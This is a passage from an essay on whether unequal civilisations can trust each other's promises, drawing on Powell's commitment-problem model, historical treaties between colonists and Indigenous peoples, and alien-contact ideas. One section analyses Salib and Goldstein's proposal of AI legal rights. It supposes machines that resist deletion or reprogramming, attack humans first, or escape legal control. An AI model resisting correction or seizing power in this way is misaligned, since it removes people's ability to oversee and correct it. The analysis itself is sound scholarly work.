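Any binding promise between 0.3 and 0.5 would work. But in the second period, the rising side gets 0.6 by keeping its promise of 0.4, 0.7 by fighting, and 0.9 by threatening to fight and offering 0.1. The declining side can foresee this, so it won't believe the promise, however sincere the rising side is when it makes it.

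The figure of 1.1 depends on who sets the later terms. Powell's analysis shows the most a rising side could credibly concede. It will never accept less than it could get by fighting, which here is 0.7, so it could concede up to 0.3. Peace would then be worth 1.3 to the declining side, the same as war. If the declining side's later chance of winning were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the rising side could concede no more than 0.2, and war would be the better choice for the declining side whoever set the terms.

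Powell states this as a general condition. Let *M*₁ be what the rising side can secure by fighting, *M*₂ what the declining side can secure, and *B* everything there is to divide. Leaving out the discount for later benefits, bargaining must break down if:

*M*₁(later) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)]

The left side is the increase in what the rising power can take by force, and the right side is the value that fighting now would destroy. In the example, the rising power could secure 0.5 now and 0.7 later, an increase of 0.2, and a war would destroy 2 − (0.5 + 1.3), which is also 0.2. A slightly larger shift would make war certain.

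Speed matters because the condition compares one period with the next. If the same shift happened gradually, the growth in any one period might be small enough for the two sides to bargain over. So a rising civilisation that wanted to be left alone would have a reason to slow its rise, if its neighbour could see it doing so.

The commitment problem would arise even if the two sides were fighting over something they couldn't divide, such as control of a planet. Powell points out that they could avoid the damage of a war by drawing lots, with each side given the same chance of winning as it would have in the war. But the loser might refuse to hand the planet over.

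Powell also describes a cause of war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. Permanently maintaining enough forces to deter a neighbour can cost more than one attempt to eliminate it. A civilisation that relied on deterrence instead of trust might eventually attack for this reason.

### Salib and Goldstein's proposal

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, hope to avoid a war between humans and machines by giving machines legal rights. They have in mind machines that have roughly human abilities, pursue goals different from ours, and can anticipate what we will do. Under present law, companies own their AI systems and can delete or reprogram them. A machine with its own goals would have reason to resist, so humans would have reason to act before it could.

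Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is the machines' payoff:

| | Humans leave machines alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| Machines leave humans alone | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| Machines attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Threatening to punish the machines adds no deterrence, because they already expect humans to destroy them. A legal right not to be deleted might help, since machines might then obey humans who exploited them rather than rebel. But the arrangement is fragile. The machines must get more than the 1,000 they could expect from fighting, and the humans more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the machines alone. A total of 5,000 could be split into 1,500 for the machines and 3,500 for the humans, but no split of 3,999 would meet both conditions. Every gain for the machines is a loss for the humans, so the machines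 would expect humans to repeal the right once it became too burdensome.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to punish it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing power in return for a new vaccine. In their model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side does best by keeping the peace if the other does too.

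Salib and Goldstein's argument requires only that a living trading partner be worth more than a dead one's possessions. It doesn't rely on retaliation, so Fearon's gunslinger example doesn't refute it. Fearon argues that repeated dealings can't make gunslingers cooperate, because a dead man can't retaliate.

Passing 5,000 is not enough to make peace safe, though. If lasting trade is worth *V* to each side, trading is the better choice only for a side that thinks the chance of an attack is low enough:

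chance that the other side will trade > 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000)

If *V* is 5,001, a side has to be 99.9% sure of the other. If *V* is 6,000, which takes 2,000 exchanges, 50% is enough, and if *V* is 10,000, 17% is enough. Trade therefore reduces the need for trust, provided both sides expect it to continue for a long time.

They must also care about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges, but if discounting is too steep, no number of exchanges is enough. If each exchange is worth δ times as much as the one before, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. A side that discounts the future by 1% a year would need at least 17 exchanges a year. Humans and machines on the same planet could easily trade that often, but civilisations 200 light years apart could not.

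A more serious problem is that the model gives a successful attacker 5,000 once and nothing afterwards. A machine that defeated us could presumably keep producing things with what it took. If it earned 3 a round on its own, the total gains from trade would never catch up with those from attacking. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade could stay profitable for a long time because of comparative advantage, and that the more capable a machine is, the more it gains by leaving lesser tasks to humans. They concede that this argument fails if humans can do nothing useful, or if the machine lacks something humans need to survive, such as energy.

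Suppose trade is added to the two-period example and is worth 0.15 to the rising side in each period. In the second period, keeping its promise to leave the declining side 0.4 now brings the rising side 0.75, more than the 0.7 it would get by fighting. But it may be able to break the promise without a war. If it takes back 0.3, the declining side is left with 0.1, which is all it could expect from fighting, so its only response is to stop trading. That will deter the rising side only if trade is worth more than 0.3 to it.

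### When one side can overturn the law

Rights of this kind last only while neither side can overturn the law. Salib and Goldstein accept much of this objection. They concede that neither side can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the courts. They expect rights to make a difference only for machines of moderate power, because weak machines are no threat and "we are dead either way" against machines that could defeat us almost without risk.

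They illustrate how the balance of power matters with a hypothetical war between humans and machines that would destroy a fifth of all resources. If each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% of the original resources on average, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. But if the machines had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, they could expect about 98%. They would then have reason to keep the peace only if humanity's share were no more than about 2%.

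Rights might even help a machine reach that position, by letting it grow rich and buy more computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. Machines could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and they would have to report how they used their computing power. They would have no right to copy themselves freely or to keep their abilities private. Penalties would depend on how far an offence helped a machine escape control, even if it did no immediate harm.

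In Powell's terms, these duties keep the shift in power small and slow. They work as long as a machine has more to lose in court than it can gain by breaking them. A machine that is one step from escaping the reach of any court would be the most tempted to break them, and the threat of a fine would deter it least. Salib and Goldstein mention a 2025 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI systems to want to obey the law. Such training could restrain a machine that no longer feared punishment, but we would then depend on its motives, which is what Sparrow objects to.

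Realists in international relations think states obey international law only when it suits them, and one could say the same of law between humans and machines. Salib and Goldstein answer that companies, judges and police already live under a working legal system and mostly follow it. Even if the law couldn't change what anyone gains from peace, it could still help in an assurance game by showing each side what to expect of the other. This is a good answer while humans run the courts. Once machines are stronger, they would need their own reason to keep the law, such as the one Hanson gives, that the strong might use it to keep the peace among themselves.

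Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant the rights early, while machines are still weak. Humans would be giving up the chance to exploit them, so the grant would be a costly signal of peaceful intentions. By Kydd's standard, the signal is convincing only if humans who planned to revoke the rights later would be unwilling to send it. But such humans might willingly give up a few years of unpaid work from weak machines to lull the machines into trust. The signal would also address the machines' doubts about humans, though humans will be the ones needing reassurance later.

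There is some evidence that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But none of this research concerns a party so strong that it could take everything without a fight.

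Salib and Goldstein also give an example from Portugal, where inquisitors singled out rich merchants of Jewish descent because they could seize their wealth. This damaged Portuguese trade, as foreign merchants grew reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones when they couldn't recover a loan if the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower. The Inquisition kept what it took while others bore most of the losses, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it. A powerful civilisation might likewise gain from trading with a weaker one, yet contain a group that would gain more by robbing it.

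## Unequal contact between human societies: treaties and non-contact

Separate societies of unequal strength have made each other promises, often in writing, so we can check whether the stronger side kept them. In his blog post *Aliens*, Turchin calls history the only empirical basis for predicting what contact with extraterrestrials would be like.

He is pessimistic about what it shows. He argues that people have become less likely to die by violence over the last few thousand years mainly because they learned to cooperate in larger groups and suppressed fighting within them, which does little to protect outsiders. Wars between culturally dissimilar peoples have led to genocide and other atrocities more often than wars between similar ones, because most people are reluctant to kill humans but can persuade themselves that very different humans don't count as human. Aliens wouldn't need to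 persuade themselves, since we would in fact belong to a different species.

Human history can make trust between radically different civilisations look harder or easier than it would be, because both sides were always human. They ate the same food and wanted the same land, so the record probably exaggerates how much civilisations with different needs would quarrel. They were also vulnerable to the same diseases. European germs devastated the peoples of the Americas, but would be unlikely to do the same to creatures with a different biology. Other similarities can make trust look easier, since humans who meet can learn each other's languages within a few years and can marry. The gaps in power were also small by cosmic standards, since someone with a bow can still kill someone with a musket.

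### Two vessels on one river

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, are a confederacy of nations from what is now New York State. Their best-known statement about living beside strangers is the Two Row Wampum, a belt of shell beads with two purple rows on a white background. Powless's *Two Row Wampum* gives the story told by the Onondaga, one of these nations. In 1613 the Mohawks, another of the nations, noticed Dutch people clearing land beside the Hudson River. The Dutch suggested that the Haudenosaunee call them "Father" and be called "Son" in return. The Haudenosaunee refused, because a father has the authority to tell his son what to do, and proposed "Brothers" instead.

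One purple row represents a canoe that carries the Haudenosaunee's language, government and ceremonies, and the other represents a ship that carries those of the Dutch. The vessels travel side by side down a river, and neither people tries to steer the other's vessel. They agreed to live as friends, to settle disagreements by talking and to keep the agreement forever. The Dutch pictured the agreement as a silver chain, and the two sides spoke of "polishing the chain of friendship" when they met.

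The objection to "Father" is close to Pettit's objection to a kind master. It also rules out using the infant and its parents as a model for relations between peoples, even if that model suits Baier's account of trust. The agreement doesn't require the two sides to share any values. It forbids either side to steer the other, whether the intent is kind or hostile, so it would also forbid the Superhappies' offer to improve humanity.

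The image is less helpful on how the two sides should share land, the subject of their worst later quarrels. Powless's version forbids either side to hinder the other's way of life, and taking a people's hunting grounds surely hinders it. But the belt provides no method for dividing the land.

### The belt and the forged treaty

The belt and the oral tradition should be distinguished from the Tawagonshi Treaty, a document supposedly written in 1613, whose text Lawrence Van Loon published in 1968. IHARE's *Oral Tradition in Historical Scholarship* summarises a special issue of the *Journal of Early American History* that re-examined the document. Three linguists studied its language and concluded that it was forged. IFLA's *Journal Explores Debate on Two Row Wampum Treaty* quotes the issue's editors, Paul Otto and Jaap Jacobs, as ruling out a later copy of a lost original. Van Loon is also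 an unreliable source, since the New York State Library's catalogue of its *Van Loon, Lawrence Gwyn Collection, ca. 1939-1959* describes the papers it acquired from him as largely forgeries. The historian Robert Venables, who has examined the treaty several times, still considers it accurate.

A forged document doesn't refute the tradition. Jacobs argues that private traders had no authority in 1613 to sign a treaty for the Dutch Republic, but that they could hardly have built a fort on the Hudson in 1614 without the consent of the people who lived there. Another historian, Jon Parmenter, found the Haudenosaunee word for the relationship, *kaswentha*, in records going back to 1656. Otto thinks a belt with purple beads is more likely to date from about 1630. According to ICT's *The Disputed Myth, Metaphor and Reality of Two Row Wampum*, this should trouble only people fixated on 1613. The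 two sides probably had an informal understanding in the 1610s and made it formal in the 1630s.

The Dutch were few and far from home in either decade, and they needed local hunters to get the furs they wanted. The Haudenosaunee were at least as strong in their own country. The Two Row is a good statement of what a weaker civilisation might want from a stronger one, but the peace it first described didn't have to survive a wide power gap.

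### What happened when the balance changed

The gap widened as the colonies grew, and the American Revolution divided the confederacy. According to the National Park Service's *Treaty and Land Transaction of 1784*, the Oneida and Tuscarora broadly sided with the United States, and the other four nations with Britain. When Britain made peace in 1783, it obtained no terms for its Indian allies.

The following year, American commissioners met the Six Nations at Fort Stanwix. The Six Nations had also come to negotiate for about a dozen other peoples, but the commissioners refused to discuss anyone else. They treated the four nations as defeated enemies, which they were not, dictated the terms, and took hostages until the nations returned their prisoners of war. In exchange, the United States promised to protect the Six Nations' remaining land, but it broke that promise. The Six Nations never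 ratified the treaty.

The Six Nations of the Iroquois regained some 1,600 square miles under the Treaty of Canandaigua in 1794, according to DocsTeach. The United States was then at war with other Indian nations in Ohio and had good reason to keep the Six Nations out of it. But news of a crushing American victory there weakened the Seneca's position in the negotiations. Crooked Lake Review (1994) calls the treaty "the beginning of the end of their hold on ancestral lands", since the Iroquois were no longer a threat to anybody.

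The Onondaga once had nearly 4,000 square miles and now have 7,500 acres, about 0.3% of that. Hill's *Rejected by US courts, Onondaga Nation take centuries-old land rights case* reports how they tried to get some of it back. New York State acquired most of the land from 1788 onwards, beginning with a sale by people who, the Haudenosaunee told President Washington, had no authority to sell. The Onondaga protested to Washington and to Congress, and in 2005 they sued. Five years later a judge dismissed the case because it came too late and would disrupt the people who had settled on the land. A rule like that rewards the stronger side for waiting, because the longer it keeps what it took, the more innocent people a remedy would disturb.

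The Onondaga then turned to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which agreed in 2023 to consider whether the United States had denied them equality before the law and a fair hearing. The Commission refused to consider their claim to the property itself because of when the events took place, according to the *Petitioners Merits Brief* (2023). The United States doesn't regard the Commission's opinions as binding and has ignored at least one before.

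Britain also made a promise to the Six Nations in 1784, when it granted them about 950,000 acres in Ontario in return for their help in the American Revolutionary War. Latkowski (2026), in *‘A long time coming’ for Six Nations as historical land claim court*, reports that the Six Nations sued Canada and Ontario in 1995 over the sale of this land, and that the trial opened in October 2026. Canada and Ontario deny that the grant was a treaty.

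### One treaty in two languages

Britain and the Māori of New Zealand agreed on a treaty at Waitangi in 1840, but they signed it in two versions. More than 500 chiefs signed the Māori text and only about 40 the English one, according to 1News' *Te Tiriti* (2024). Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, sets out the main differences:

| | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| What the chiefs gave the Crown | "all the rights and powers of sovereignty" | *Kawanatanga*, or governorship |
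| What they kept | "undisturbed possession" of lands, forests, fisheries and other property | *Tino rangatiratanga*, the unqualified exercise of chieftainship over their lands, dwelling places and other possessions |

NZHistory explains that "sovereignty" was difficult to translate because Māori had no direct equivalent. Chiefs governed their own areas, and nobody ruled the whole country. *Kawanatanga* was an adapted English word that Māori knew from the Bible and from the governor of New South Wales. *Translation of the te reo Māori text* (Kawharu, 1989) translates the Māori text back into English and is meant to show how the signers would have understood it. It begins with the Queen's wish to preserve the chiefs' authority and their lands. Te Papa records that William Colenso, a missionary who was present, feared that the chiefs did not understand what they were signing.

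But Te Ara's *Māori- and English-language versions* suggests that the discussions before the signings may have mattered more than either text, so bad translation may not be the main explanation. The Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates claims under the treaty, examined those discussions and concluded in 2014 that the chiefs had not ceded sovereignty. It found that the British representative, William Hobson, and his missionary interpreters had explained the treaty to the chiefs in much the same terms as the Māori text. If so, the two sides understood each other fairly well in 1840, and the Crown later acted on the English text, which few chiefs had signed.

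According to the article *Treaty of Waitangi* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the Crown has always held that Māori agreed to give up sovereignty, whereas the chiefs may have expected to share power on equal terms. The disagreement contributed to wars between 1845 and 1872, after which the government mostly ignored the treaty. In 1877 a New Zealand court dismissed it as "a simple nullity".

Baier warned that a trusted party with discretion can pass off malice as an honest mistake. The differences between the English and Māori texts of the Treaty of Waitangi gave the Crown plenty of room to do this. A perfect translator would have made the breach easier to see, but would not have given Māori any means of stopping it. Between civilisations that can barely communicate, the stronger side might be able to pass off a breach as a mistake even if the treaty had only one text.

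New Zealand eventually created a remedy. A 1975 Act set up the Waitangi Tribunal and required it to "decide issues raised by the differences between" the two texts, in the words of the Tribunal's *Meaning of the treaty*. Settlements with Māori groups followed from the early 1990s. In most cases the Tribunal can only make recommendations, so the government still decides what to do about its own broken promises. Even so, Māori have obtained much more than the Onondaga. By 1975 Māori were voters in the same state as the settlers' descendants, and could lobby, protest and sue within it. Civilisations that stayed apart would not share such institutions.

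A remedy that arrives after 135 years is also a weak deterrent. A government that discounts the future by 3% a year would give a penalty 135 years away less than 2% of the weight of an immediate one. The settlements may do some justice to the signers' descendants, but the prospect of them could hardly have restrained anyone in the 1840s.

### Black ships in Edo Bay

Most writers on alien contact imagine that the stronger side is thousands or millions of years ahead. In an essay for the website Centauri Dreams, the retired American diplomat Michael Michaud asks what would happen if the lead were only about a century, and uses the American opening of Japan as his example.

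Japan had confined foreign trade to Nagasaki for more than two centuries. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships to the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, with a letter demanding that Japan open its ports. The Japanese had put up screens in front of unfinished forts, apparently to suggest hidden strength, but the Americans detected the ruse with a telescope. Perry fired blanks from his 73 guns and warned that he would destroy the Japanese if they fought. He returned in February 1854 with ten ships and 1,600 men, and obtained a treaty after a month of negotiations. None of the Americans spoke Japanese, so the two sides communicated through Dutch. Perry believed he had made the agreement with the emperor's representatives, because he did not understand that the shogun was the real ruler.

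Michaud finds the case fairly hopeful because the Americans got their way without violence and the Japanese, though much weaker, insisted on ceremonies that treated them as equals. But Perry could show restraint because the Japanese believed his threats. The agreement was also a threat, like Grace's offer to spare the ants if they moved. The Japanese had reason to rely on Perry's interest in trade, but not to trust him.

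Japan was also able to grow stronger. Readers commenting on Michaud's essay pointed out that it modernised quickly enough to defeat Russia in a war about fifty years later. Western powers had meanwhile imposed further treaties that limited Japan's tariffs and exempted their citizens from its courts. Japan ended the exemption in 1899 and recovered control of its tariffs in 1911. The Western powers gave up these privileges as Japan became strong enough to make refusal awkward, as one would expect if strength decided the terms.

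Japan could catch up because it could buy the machines, hire the engineers and send students abroad to learn how everything worked, and because the knowledge came from people with minds like their own. A civilisation a million years behind might not be able to understand the other side's textbooks. A stronger side that expected its neighbour to catch up would also have to worry about the commitment problem, which the Americans apparently did not worry about in 1853.

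### An island that nobody may visit

The stronger side can also choose to stay away. The Sentinelese live by hunting, fishing and gathering on North Sentinel Island, which belongs to India and lies in the Bay of Bengal. No outsider speaks their language. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, took an elderly couple and four children from the island to the colonial capital. They fell ill, the couple died, and Portman sent the children home with presents. On nearby islands, contact with the British helped reduce the Great Andamanese from several thousand people to a few dozen.

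Indian officials and anthropologists began leaving gifts on the beaches of North Sentinel Island in 1967, and in 1991 some islanders took coconuts directly from the visitors. India ended these visits later in the 1990s, partly for fear of bringing in disease. Indian law now forbids anyone to approach the island, and patrols watch the surrounding sea. When a helicopter came to look for survivors after the 2004 tsunami, an islander aimed an arrow at it. The Sentinelese killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018, and India did not try to punish the islanders.

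India is vastly more powerful than the Sentinelese and has mostly left them alone for about thirty years. This is hard to call trust, because Baier described trust as an alternative to vigilance and the Sentinelese are extremely vigilant. They may not be relying on India either, since they probably don't know about the law that keeps most visitors away and may well credit their arrows instead.

India still dominates the Sentinelese on Pettit's account, because it could end its non-contact policy at any time without asking them. Gädeke's narrower account, which counts power as domination only when laws or settled practices support it, probably has the same implication, since Indian law treats the island as Indian territory. Waldron would reply that what matters is how likely India is to interfere, and that the Sentinelese face less interference than most people.

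The usual remedy for domination is to give the weaker side some control over the stronger. The Sentinelese can't have a say in India's policy, because even asking them whether they want to be left alone would require the contact that the policy exists to prevent. The islanders shoot arrows at visitors, which shows clearly enough that they don't want any, but not whether they would want a vaccine if they knew what one was.

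### The Prime Directive and the zoo

The Prime Directive in *Star Trek* is a well-known fictional rule of this kind. It forbids the crews of Starfleet, an exploration service, from interfering with the development of alien societies, even to save their own lives. Centauri Dreams' *Toward a New ‘Prime Directive’* (2012) quotes one version, which is based on each species' right "to live in accordance with its normal cultural evolution". Crews may not give superior knowledge or technology to a society that cannot handle it wisely.

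The essay points out that someone has to judge what is wise for an alien society and what its normal development would be, and that the stronger side always does so. If every civilisation followed the Prime Directive strictly, only those at the same level could meet. The directive also binds only Starfleet, so private citizens can interfere as they like.

Lawyers have tried to develop "metalaw", a law for relations between all intelligent species. Andrew Haley, who coined the term in 1956, thought the Golden Rule was dangerous because treatment that we would like might kill an alien. He proposed treating others as *they* would want. Robert Freitas objected that we would have to interact with them to find out what they want, which could do the harm we were trying to avoid. India faces the same problem with the Sentinelese.

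In 1970 the Austrian lawyer Ernst Fasan published eleven rules of metalaw. They give every species a right to self-determination, living space and self-defence, and they require everyone to keep treaties and repair any damage they cause. They would have ruled out most of what happened at Fort Stanwix. But the engineer Giancarlo Genta pointed out that humans wrote these rules alone, and that older species may already have their own. Like the Treaty of Waitangi, a code of metalaw would need someone to enforce it against the stronger side.

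The zoo hypothesis puts humans in the position of an isolated people protected from contact. The astronomer John Ball suggested in 1973 that advanced civilisations may know about us and deliberately avoid contact so that we can develop undisturbed. This would explain why we see no sign of them, but we would also see none if they didn't exist. Ball also described a version in which the Earth is a laboratory and we are the experiment, and called it "morbid" and "grotesque".

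The main objection is that everyone would have to obey. A single civilisation, or a dissident group within one, could end our isolation by sending a message. If the chance of a breach were only one in a thousand per century, the chance of a million years without one would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. India has a navy and only one small island to guard, but the missionary still got ashore. Defenders answer that one very old civilisation may have enough power to impose the rule on all the others. That would make the zoo more plausible, but it would also put every species in it, including the other keepers, under that civilisation's control.

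If we discovered that we lived in such a zoo, the keepers would dominate us whatever their reasons for leaving us alone. We could trust them if we believed they wished us well, but could only rely on them if we thought they were merely indifferent, or curious about how we would turn out.

### Which promises lasted

The stronger side's behaviour in these cases followed its needs and fears fairly closely.

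| Case | What the stronger side needed or feared | Courts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Haudenosaunee, early 1600s | Furs, and the consent of strong neighbours | None in common | Peace for at least a generation |
| United States and Six Nations, after 1783 | Little, apart from the Ohio war | The stronger side's, which ruled the Onondaga too late | Broken promises |
| Britain and Māori, after 1840 | Less as settlers multiplied | The stronger side's, with a special tribunal from 1975 | Broken promises, then partial repair |
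| United States and Japan, after 1853 | Open ports, and later a powerful Japan | None in common | Terms under threat, which improved as Japan grew stronger |
| India and the Sentinelese, since the 1990s | Almost nothing | Indian law, which restrains outsiders | Restraint without any promise |

The weaker side benefited while the stronger side had a rival. Britain was useful to four of the Six Nations until it made peace with the Americans without them, and the war in Ohio gave all six a little bargaining power until the Americans won it. Distance helped only when the stronger side went home afterwards. Perry's sailors left Japan, but the settlers in New York and New Zealand stayed and wanted land. Interstellar colonists would presumably stay too. Having different needs from outsiders has helped the Sentinelese, but it will help only as long as those needs stay different.

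Five cases can't show which of these conditions matters most. Four conditions that can each be present or absent make sixteen combinations, so most combinations have no example here. Several conditions also changed together. When Britain withdrew, the four nations lost a protector and much of their bargaining power with the Americans at the same time, so the effects of the two losses can't be separated. The cases are also famous, which biases the sample in ways that are hard to correct. Promises that both sides quietly kept attract few lawsuits or historians, and peoples whom strangers destroyed at once left no agreements to study.

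A few cases can still refute a sweeping claim. The early peace on the Hudson shows that peoples with different languages, religions and governments can live side by side without either ruling the other, and Fort Stanwix shows that a written promise of protection is not enough. North Sentinel shows that a vastly stronger society can leave a weaker one alone, but India has given up little by doing so, because it has little use for the island. Great Nicobar, in the same Indian territory, lies close to a major shipping route, and India has approved a port, an airport and a new town there. The island's forests are home to the Shompen, many of whom also avoid outsiders.
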